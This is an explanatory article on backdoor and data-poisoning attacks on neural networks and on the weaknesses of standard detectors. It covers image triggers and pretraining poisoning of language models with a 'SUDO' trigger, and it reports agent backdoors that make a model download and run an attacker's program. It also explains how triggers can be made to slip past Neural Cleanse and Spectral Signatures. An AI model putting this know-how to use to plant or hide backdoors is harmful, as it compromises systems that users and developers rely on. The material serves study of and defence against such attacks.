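# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on neural networks, and why environmental triggers are hard to detect

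## What a backdoor is and how it is planted

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that someone has deliberately planted. The network works normally until a particular signal appears, and then it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Researchers call this signal the trigger, and many call the backdoor a trojan. Most published attacks target image classifiers, but others target speech recognition, malware detection and language models. In the simplest attacks, the trigger is a small block of pixels pasted into a picture. It can also be a pair of sunglasses, the echo of a room or the number of inputs a server handles at once. Some researchers who have tried triggers like these report that the standard detectors miss them. How far this is true, and why, depends a good deal on how the backdoor was planted.

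### Training, poisoning and backdoors

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "lorry" for photographs. Its developers train it on examples, each labelled with the right answer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. The trained network is then used on inputs that nobody has labelled. Because the network learns its behaviour from the training examples, anyone who can change them can change how it behaves.

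Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It predates the current kind of neural network. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. That attack targeted software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms, and it only made the software perform badly. Poisoning that only lowers accuracy is usually easy to notice because the ordinary performance figures drop, but a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. A backdoor also differs from targeted poisoning, in which the attacker gets the model to misread a few specific inputs chosen beforehand, because a backdoor's trigger works on inputs the attacker has never seen.

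Evasion is a different attack, in which the model hasn't been tampered with and the training data are clean. The attacker searches for a small change to an input, an "adversarial example", that makes the model give a wrong answer. This exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor is deliberately trained in. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because whether a weakness counts as a backdoor depends partly on the model's history, which can't be read from its weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes the trouble this caused. If a detector finds a patch that reliably flips a model's answers, it may have found a trojan or merely an adversarial pattern that happens to work on most images. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes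 can look much the same. The programme's testers tried to keep the cases apart by making their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false positives remained a major problem.

### Who controls what

Attackers differ in how much of this process they can influence. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) assumes a fairly weak attacker, who can add some mislabelled examples to the training data but doesn't control the training or know the resulting weights. Such an attacker could post a poisoned dataset on a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and wait for a victim to download it, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes.

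An attacker who runs the whole training process, such as an outside firm hired by a developer who lacks the computing power, can tamper with the code as well as the data. Other attackers edit the finished weights directly, without poisoning any data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe an extreme version, in which the model looks benign on delivery and a single flipped bit in the computer's memory switches the backdoor on. A defender who searches the training data for suspicious examples will not detect any of these attacks.

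After planting a backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger in front of the model. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. If the trigger is made of edited pixels, the attacker needs access to the victim's image pipeline while it runs, which Wenger and colleagues regard as a "rather strong assumption". Putting on a scarf needs no such access, so scarves are interesting to an attacker whether or not detectors can find them. However, in the face-recognition setting of Wenger and colleagues, the attacker must first collect photographs of people from the dataset wearing the object.

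Defenders also differ in what they can inspect. Some have the training data, some have only the finished model, and others can only query the model or monitor its live inputs. TrojAI concentrated on defenders who have only the model, because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. These defenders have a hard task because they must infer a trigger that may never have appeared in any input available for testing. Someone monitoring live inputs will at least have the input containing the trigger when an attack comes.

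### The trigger as a function, and the joint loss

The usual formal treatment makes the trigger a function that takes an input and returns a changed input. Abbasi and colleagues write it as $T(x;\tau)$, where $x$ is the image and $\tau$ holds the details, such as the position and content of a patch. Abad and colleagues add two conditions. The changed input must stay close to the original, and the model $f$ must map it to the target label $y_t$ with high probability:

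$$d(T(x),x)\le\varepsilon_1,\qquad P\big(f(T(x))=y_t\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon_2,$$

with $d$ some measure of distance and both $\varepsilon$'s small. Their example is a blend, $T(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p$, which mixes a little of a fixed pattern $p$ into the whole picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, no pixel moves by more than 0.1, and yet nearly every pixel moves.

To plant the backdoor by poisoning, the attacker mixes $m$ triggered examples $x'_j$, all with the label $y_t$, into $n$ clean ones. Ordinary training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the sum which Wenger and colleagues call the joint loss:

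$$\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} l(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here $l$ is the loss on a single example. The developer's software computes the two sums as a single total over all the examples, because nothing marks the poisoned ones. Both parts can fall together because the trigger is absent, or nearly so, from the clean examples, so the rule "trigger present, answer $y_t$" adds almost nothing to the clean loss. Wenger and colleagues tested this with glasses as the trigger. Over a range of learning rates (the size of the training steps), the settings that gave a low clean loss also planted the backdoor. The clean loss followed much the same path as in a model without a backdoor, so a developer watching it would have had little reason for suspicion.

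The formula allows the label $y_t$ on a poisoned example to be either wrong or correct. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a dog and labels it "frog", and a person who looks through the data may spot the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of frogs, often after distorting them so that the network can learn the trigger more easily than the frog's own features. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, because in some fields outsiders can submit data and somebody else labels it. The standard example is malware detection, where anyone can upload a file and antivirus software assigns the label.

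### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a classifier for ten kinds of animal on 10,000 images, 1,000 of each kind. An attacker has taken 100 of them, none showing a frog, stamped a small yellow square in the corner and changed the labels to "frog". The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added:

$$\rho=\frac{100}{10{,}000}=1\%.$$

(Had the attacker added 100 new images and left the old ones alone, it would be 100 out of 10,100, or 0.99%.)

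The developer tests the model on 2,000 fresh images, 200 of each animal, with no yellow squares. It gets 1,890 right, a clean accuracy of 94.5%. An identical model trained on the unaltered data gets 1,900 right, or 95%. With a test set of this size, the statistical error on either figure is about half a percentage point, so the difference is too small to reveal the backdoor. In practice, the developer usually has no clean model to compare with.

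The attacker runs a different test. Of the 2,000 images, 1,800 show something other than a frog. With the yellow square added, the model calls 1,746 of them frogs:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1{,}746}{1{,}800}=97\%.$$

The backdoor-free twin, given the same 1,800 images with the same square, classifies 18 of them, or 1%, as frogs. The count leaves out real frogs because, with them included, even a backdoor-free ten-class model scores around 10%. Wenger and colleagues list that figure for their backdoor-free models, which had to distinguish ten people.

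Published poisoning rates vary widely. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks at 0.005%, which would be half an image in this example and makes sense only for very large datasets. Wenger and colleagues used a few thousand photographs and report their main results at 25%. Readers therefore need the poisoning rate as well as the success rate to judge how hard an attack was.

### Where a trigger enters

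The yellow square is a trigger made by editing a file. Following a signal from its source to the model's answer helps show what else a trigger can be.

An input begins as a physical stimulus, such as a face or a spoken word. It travels to a sensor through the air, where the walls of a room may add an echo, or over a radio link, which adds noise. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, describes how a transducer in the sensor turns the stimulus into a weak electrical signal, and how circuits then amplify the signal, filter out noise and convert it into numbers. Software may resize or compress this digital input before it reaches the model. The server running the model also has its own conditions, such as how many inputs it processes together.

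An attacker adds a pixel-level trigger after the sensor has captured the input, by pasting a patch into the digital image or shifting every pixel slightly. The formula $f(T(x))$ describes this edit exactly. For sound, the equivalent is an edit to the recording. An environmental trigger is a property of the scene, the medium or the running conditions, so it doesn't require anyone to edit the file.

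Physical triggers are objects or sounds that a sensor records. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic-sign recognition, lists stickers, traffic cones, footballs and laser dots among the triggers already tried; an attacker can project the laser dots from a distance. *CIS-BA* (2025), on object detection, mentions an attack in which turning an object to a certain angle sets off the backdoor, though few kinds of object turn that way in real life. For sound, *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) strictly limits the attacker, who cannot alter the recording and can only make a noise in the room that the microphone picks up along with the speech.

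Channel triggers enter one step later, in the medium that carries the speech. The speaker and the words are unchanged, and the room's echo or the radio link's noise level activates the backdoor.

The triggers at the far end are conditions of the serving system. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) uses the batch size, the number of inputs the server processes at once, as its trigger. Inspecting the input would not reveal this trigger, because the input is ordinary. The same paper mentions backdoors that activate after JPEG compression. These are a borderline case, because compression changes the digital file, but the victim's own software may do the compressing.

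The formal definition fits environmental triggers badly because $T$ takes a digital image and returns a slightly different one. When the trigger is a real pair of sunglasses, there is no original image, only a photograph of someone wearing them and perhaps another of the same person without them, taken at a different moment. The change in pixels needn't be small, and it varies with pose and lighting. A detection method that searches for one fixed, small change to the input may therefore find nothing, because such a change may not exist.

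### Three properties under one word

The word "environmental" covers three properties of a trigger. The trigger may extend over much of the input, it may look or sound so natural that a person who noticed it would think nothing of it, and it may originate before or outside the digital input. These properties often occur together but don't have to, so a trigger's origin in the environment does not necessarily explain why it is hard to detect.

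| Trigger | Covers much of the input | Looks or sounds natural | Arises before or outside the digital input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square pasted into a file | no | no | no |
| Faint pattern blended over a whole file | yes | no, if anyone can see it | no |
| Sepia filter applied to a file | yes | yes | no |
| Reflection added to a file | often | yes | no |
| Sunglasses on a face | partly | yes | yes |
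| Laser dot on an object | no | hardly | yes |
| Echo of a room | yes | yes | yes |
| Batch size on a server | input unchanged | does not apply | yes |

The faint blend affects the whole image, as a change in lighting would, but it is a digital edit. The sepia filter goes further. TrojAI's testers used colour filters of this kind, called "instagram triggers", and Reese and colleagues point out that they challenge the many detectors that look for a compact patch. Because these filters are applied digitally, without a camera or a physical scene, any detector that fails on them does so because the trigger covers the whole image.

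A trigger made digitally can also look natural. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detection, describes an attack called Refool, which plants triggers that look like reflections in a window. The attacker makes the reflection on a computer, but a person looking at the picture sees nothing odd. Triggers that cover a large area can still look unnatural. According to *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), earlier methods for finding triggers handled either small patches or noise spread over the whole image, and both kinds of trigger are unnatural and nearly impossible to produce in front of a real camera.

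So when a detector misses a pair of sunglasses, there are at least three possible explanations, each with a different remedy. Experiments with real cameras, microphones or simulated radio links can show that a trigger works and that a given detector misses it, but most of them change several properties at once. Sunglasses differ from a yellow square in size, appearance and origin, so comparing the two alone can't show which difference mattered. Benchmarks compare detectors fairly by running them on the same triggers, but a benchmark made up of digital edits can test only the effects of size and appearance.

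In blind tests such as TrojAI, the people who build the detectors never see the models used for scoring, so they can't tune their methods to the answers. Such a test is informative about environmental triggers only if the organisers included some. Reports from deployed systems would establish whether attackers use these triggers, but a backdoor that works well leaves few traces to report. Only theory can cover detectors that nobody has built yet, and its results rest on assumptions about the attacker that may not hold in practice.

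## Laboratory attacks with digital triggers

Much of the research on backdoors builds on two papers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the attacker control of the whole training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker can only add a few examples to someone else's training data. Both groups made nearly all their triggers digitally, but also tried a real object in front of a camera.

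### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer specifies the network's structure, receives the finished weights and accepts them if the network does well on a private set of test images. A dishonest firm could add a second network that recognises the trigger and overrides the first, but the customer would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues asked whether a network with the specified structure could learn both to classify images and to respond to the trigger.

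BadNets first tested its attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a small network that reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in the original images. The researchers added triggered copies of randomly chosen digits to the training data, with labels they chose. Using the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In another version, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4, and this worked on over 99% of triggered images.

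A more realistic test used a system that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and pasted digitally onto the sign. The three backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. A careful customer might still have noticed a problem with the bomb-trigger network, because its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3% without the backdoor.

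Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The yellow squares in its training images had all been added by software, so the backdoor had carried over from edited images to a real object. The test used only one sign, and the paper gives no success rate for different distances, angles or weather.

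Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a customer retrains the network for a new task. They kept the early layers of a network backdoored on American signs, which pick out shapes, and retrained the later layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network with the same history but no backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the trigger's appearance alone explains only a small part of the drop. They had also found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and they increased the effect by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons by 20. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the network without a backdoor, while accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. The surviving backdoor was much weaker than the original. The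 trigger made mistakes more common, but the experiment did not test whether the attacker could still choose the answer.

An attacker also has to get a backdoored model to its victims. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without a checksum in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of ready-trained models. A checksum is a short code that lets users check whether a file has been altered. One well-known model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and nobody mentioned this in the 24 comments below it.

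### Blended patterns and real glasses

Chen and colleagues considered a weaker attacker, such as an employee who can add a few pictures to the training data for a face-recognition badge system but knows neither the model nor the other training pictures. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, on which a model trained without poisoned data was 97.83% accurate.

Their simplest attack used one photograph as the trigger. They added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data under another person's name. In ten repetitions with different photographs, the model gave that name every time, both to the photograph and to new noisy copies. This attack works for only one face, so they also tried patterns that would work on anyone's.

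One method was to blend a pattern into the whole picture, using the formula $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p$ from the previous section. The attacker can keep the blend faint in the training data, where somebody might look at it, and make it stronger during the attack. Chen and colleagues added 115 training pictures with 20% random noise, which they found hard to notice by eye. The model then gave the target's name to 53.74% of faces blended with 20% noise and 97.43% of faces blended with 50% noise. When they blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into the 115 training pictures at 2%, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with a 20% blend.

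Chen and colleagues also pasted glasses onto the faces. When they blended purple sunglasses into 57 training pictures at 20% strength and showed them at full strength afterwards, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. With large black-framed reading glasses in the same 57 pictures, it succeeded 7.25% of the time. They suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they change a larger part of the face. The area a trigger covers therefore affects how easily an attacker can plant it, as well as how easily a defender can find it later.

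The 57 pictures are only about 0.01% of the 600,000 images in the dataset. But the dataset has fewer than 500 pictures per person on average, so they would make up more than a tenth of the pictures under a typical target's name. Somebody who checked that person's folder would have had a fair chance of finding them.

For the test with real glasses, five friends were photographed from five angles in a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses. Chen and colleagues tested each person's photographs on a model that had not been trained on pictures of that person. They found that digitally edited pictures alone were not enough for this attack, so they also added 20 real photographs of the other four friends to the training data. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five people after 40 poisoned pictures, 20 of them real, but stayed below 100% for the others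 even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 poisoned pictures at least one of each person's five photographs fooled the model. Chen and colleagues call this a severe threat, though it would be less useful to an intruder who has only one attempt.

### Triggers that are harder to notice

Most of the pictures in these attacks had the wrong label, so a person checking the data could have noticed them. Later researchers removed such clues, usually one at a time.

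Clean-label attacks keep the correct label, but a picture of a frog labelled "frog" gives the network little reason to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore used adversarial changes to make the frogs hard to recognise. These changes take some effort to produce. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Checkerboard* that most of the effective clean-label attacks need a substitute model, extra data or a long search for the right pattern.

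Yang and colleagues avoid all of this by working out the trigger on paper. They add a fixed pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$ to an image and ask which pattern would stand out most from the natural variation between photographs. Their measure of how far it stands out is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the pixels of natural images vary together. The value is large when $\delta$ changes the image in a way that photographs rarely vary. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the least natural pattern is one that switches between lighter and darker at every pixel, like a very fine checkerboard. The attacker needs no data to arrive at this, only the assumption that natural images are smooth. Whether a network will learn the pattern is a separate question, which Yang and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10,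 a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they altered 20 training images, or 0.04% of the total, and changed no pixel by more than 4% of the brightness range. The attack success rate reached 95.72%. On a set with 100 classes they needed 520 images, 0.4% of the total, and a somewhat stronger pattern to get above 83%.

A person looking through that training data would see correctly labelled pictures that look normal. Other attacks use different kinds of edit to similar effect. WaNet warps the picture very slightly, as if it were printed on stretched rubber. It adds nothing to the image, so there is no patch or overlay to find, and the pixels that change depend on what was in the picture. Frequency triggers use the fact that any image can be broken down into waves, from broad gradients to fine grain. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a fixed change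 to two of these waves. This spreads the change over the whole picture, so a detector that looks for a small suspicious area misses it.

Refool's fake window reflections, by contrast, can be plainly visible. Other attacks use a different pattern for every image. Liu and colleagues mention one that uses a neural network to hide the same short text in each picture, altering the pixels differently each time. Comparing the poisoned pictures would then reveal no shared pixel pattern, and, as with real sunglasses, a detector has no single fixed change to search for. Some attackers also train the network to produce similar activity in its inner layers for triggered and clean images, which removes a difference that several detectors depend on.

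Like the sepia filter, warping and fake reflections are digital edits, so an environmental origin can't explain why a detector misses them.

The *PASTA* attack does not need its trigger in a fixed position. It targets vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into square patches and weigh each patch against the others. Liu and colleagues found that a trigger trained into one patch also worked in neighbouring patches, whereas in older convolutional networks its effect depended heavily on its position. Faint triggers worked less well in neighbouring patches, so they placed theirs in several positions during training and alternated between adjusting the trigger and the network. They also kept the network's attention map, which records how much weight each patch gets, close to the map for a clean image. Averaged over every possible patch, the attack succeeded 99.13% of the time on four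 datasets. The attacker must run the training.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Gu and colleagues' digit experiment succeeded with triggered images making up 10% of the training data, and Yang and colleagues succeeded with 0.04%. Even such percentages would be hard to reach for large language models. Their pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses hundreds of billions of tokens (words and parts of words), mostly from the web. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, and therefore more text as models grew.

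Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and some of the smaller models on half or double that. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random places.

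The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. According to Anthropic's account of the study, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, roughly how improbable each word is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already means that the text is visibly degraded.

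The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and less strongly than the others, while results were more similar across sizes with 500.

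Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the dilution. They found the same pattern in other settings. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar results once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. In another, they gave a finished chat model a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) so that it would answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

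This result is limited because producing gibberish is easy to learn and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that the number of documents may not be the attacker's main problem, because getting any page into the training data is harder, and an attacker who managed that could make the page longer.

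*SilentCall* (autumn 2026) tested hidden commands in AI agents with 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but 250 was not a universal threshold. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. There was also an upper limit, because a model trained on more poisoned than clean examples tended to misbehave without the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

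Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training stages. They poisoned the pretraining text of three models, then trained each on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the model download a program from the attacker's website and run it. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived the clean training. The highest success rate was 92.7%, for the 4-billion-parameter model, although this counts a success if the model issues the command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable.

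Hu and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of the data took 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. They also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents, but report only that the success rate stayed above zero. A backdoor seems to need more poisoned data to produce a harmful action after further training than to produce gibberish. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether success depended on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

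One trigger was a row of ten unusual full stops, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the model would read it. It reached only 10.5% in the largest model. The 92.7% came from file paths containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on a particular company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to add anything at run time. The path still reaches the model as text, but it comes from the model's working environment, which makes it close to an environmental trigger.

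### Adding the trigger at run time

In most of these experiments, the researchers added the trigger to the test inputs with the same software that had added it to the training data. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup for systems that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. The attacker edits the image but not any other information that comes with it. The rules blocked some attacks by ruling out the answer the attacker wanted, but the network could still learn the trigger.

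Editing the input is realistic for an attacker who supplies it. Anyone can alter a photograph before uploading it to a website, or put a strange phrase on a web page for a language model to read. But a camera above a door or on a car takes its own pictures, and an attacker with enough access to edit those might be able to replace them entirely, without needing a backdoor.

Software also reproduces a trigger perfectly every time. The checkerboard of Yang and colleagues has to line up with the individual pixels of the image, and a physical object would be unlikely to do this in front of a moving camera. A slight blur would probably be enough to remove the pattern. Chen and colleagues similarly acknowledged in 2017 that blending a pattern into an entire image might not be feasible in a real attack, especially at test time. They tried glasses for this reason, and the uneven results from their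 five friends show how much less reliable a trigger can become when a person has to wear it.

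## How the standard detectors work and what each assumes

Five of the best-known defences date from 2018 and 2019, when most triggers were small patches pasted digitally into images. Each defence relies on a side effect of such an attack. Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning examine the finished model, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering examine the training data, and STRIP examines inputs as they arrive. Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first checking for one, while the other four try to find a backdoor or the examples that carry it.

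### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoors by measuring how much images must be edited to change their label. If a yellow square makes a network label any animal a frog, a small edit is enough to get a dog labelled a frog, but getting it labelled a horse takes a much larger one, because horses have no such trigger. For each label, the program searches for the smallest edit that makes the network assign that label to images of everything else, a process called trigger inversion. A label that needs an unusually small edit is probably the attacker's target, and the edit roughly reconstructs the trigger. The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled clean images and a fair amount of computing power, but not the training data.

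The edit consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every position. The edited image $x'$ is

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position and $c$ the colour channel. Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. This resembles the blend formula from the first section, except that every pixel now has its own strength. For a suspected target label $y_t$, the program looks for the mask and pattern that give

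$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images. The first term is low when the model $f$ gives the edited images the label $y_t$. The second adds up all the values in the mask, so it penalises large edits, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes so that the edit still works on more than 99% of the images.

This produces one mask size $s_t=|m|$ per label. To decide whether any is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. They take the distance of each mask size from the median and then the median of those distances. A label's outlier score is

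$$\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes are normally distributed. The program flags a label whose score is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the ten-animal classifier from the first section gives mask sizes of 15, 82, 88, 92, 95, 98, 101, 105, 110 and 118, with "frog" at 15. The median is 96.5. The distances from it, in order of size, are 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 8.5, 8.5, 13.5, 14.5, 21.5 and 81.5, so the MAD is 8.5, or 12.6 after scaling. The score for "frog" is

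$$\frac{96.5-15}{12.6}\approx 6.5,$$

which is well above the cut-off.

Now suppose the attacker uses a trigger that no small edit can imitate, and the smallest mask for "frog" is 75. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the score falls to $21.5/12.6\approx1.7$. "Frog" still has the smallest mask of the ten, but the program would flag only a mask below about 71, so the model passes. The backdoor could be just as effective as before.

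Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had a white square covering about 1% of the image as their trigger, and two, from another research group, had triggers covering 7%. In all six, the label with the smallest mask scored above 3, while in the clean versions of the same models it scored below 2. The program also flagged some labels wrongly. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. That is close to the roughly 2% that would fall beyond the cut-off by chance if the scores followed a bell curve, although the program flagged none in the clean version of the model.

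Wang and colleagues also tested larger triggers. In a model that recognised German traffic signs, they enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Once it was larger than 14 by 14, the target label no longer stood out. The largest trigger the method could detect ranged from 18% of the image for handwritten digits to 39% for the face model. They explain that when a model has more labels, it takes a larger edit to reach a label without a backdoor, so a large trigger can still look small by comparison. All of these triggers were plain white squares added by software, so size alone was enough to defeat the method.

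However, a large trigger doesn't always need a large mask. For the two models from the other group, the program found masks of 311 and 574, although the real triggers covered about 3,500 pixels each. The networks had learned to respond to something more compact than the pattern the attacker used. The method therefore depends on the size of the smallest edit that activates the backdoor, which the attacker may not know. Sunglasses cover much of a face, but if the network has learned to respond mainly to their bridge, trigger inversion could still find the backdoor.

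The comparison between labels also fails if too many labels are targets, because small masks are then no longer unusual. In the traffic-sign model, this happened once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. The program can also miss a trigger that works only on certain classes, such as dogs but not cats, because it searches for an edit that works on images of every class. Wang and colleagues caught one such backdoor by searching every pair of labels separately, which multiplies the work by the number of labels. The ordinary search already took 5.2 hours on the large face model, though a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

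### Spectral Signatures: finding the direction of greatest spread

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In the invented frog example, the images labelled "frog" include real frogs and also dogs and horses with yellow squares. These two groups are hard to separate by comparing pixels, because photographs vary so much. But a trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its internal activations. In the poisoned images, only the yellow square indicates the label "frog", so training tends to strengthen the network's response to the square, and the activations of these images may then form a separate group. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both assume that the groups separate in this way, which is called the separability assumption.

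Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For each label, they record the activations $R(x_i)$ of all $n$ images at one of the later layers and subtract the average $\hat R$. This gives a cloud of $n$ points centred on zero, in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers in the list. They then find the direction $v$ in which the cloud is most spread out. If the centred activations are the rows of a matrix, $v$ is the top right singular vector of that matrix. Each image gets the score

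$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The product with $v$ is the projection, which measures how far the image lies from the average along this direction. Squaring it counts distance on either side of the average equally.

To see why this picks out the poison, suppose that 90% of the images under a label are clean and 10% are poisoned. Suppose also that each group has a variance of 1 in every direction and that their centres are 8 units apart. Along the line joining the centres, the total variance is

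$$1+0.9\times0.1\times8^2=6.76,$$

while in every direction at right angles to that line it is still 1. The direction of greatest spread therefore runs from one group to the other. The overall average lies 0.8 units from the clean centre and 7.2 from the poisoned centre. An image at the clean centre scores $0.8^2=0.64$, and one at the poisoned centre scores $7.2^2\approx52$.

If the groups are closer together, the direction of greatest spread may reflect some ordinary difference between frogs instead. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups reliably if

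$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the clean and poisoned centres, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. At 10% poison, the centres must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart. At 1%, they must be 24.5 apart. The checkerboard attack described in the previous section needed only 20 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, or 0.4%, and for that share the proof requires almost 39. The method may still work when the groups are closer than this, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

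The last step is to delete the highest-scoring images and train a new network from scratch. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the program removes one and a half times that many from every label, including labels with no poisoned images. Because it removes images whether or not any are poisoned, the method filters the data without determining whether anyone tampered with them.

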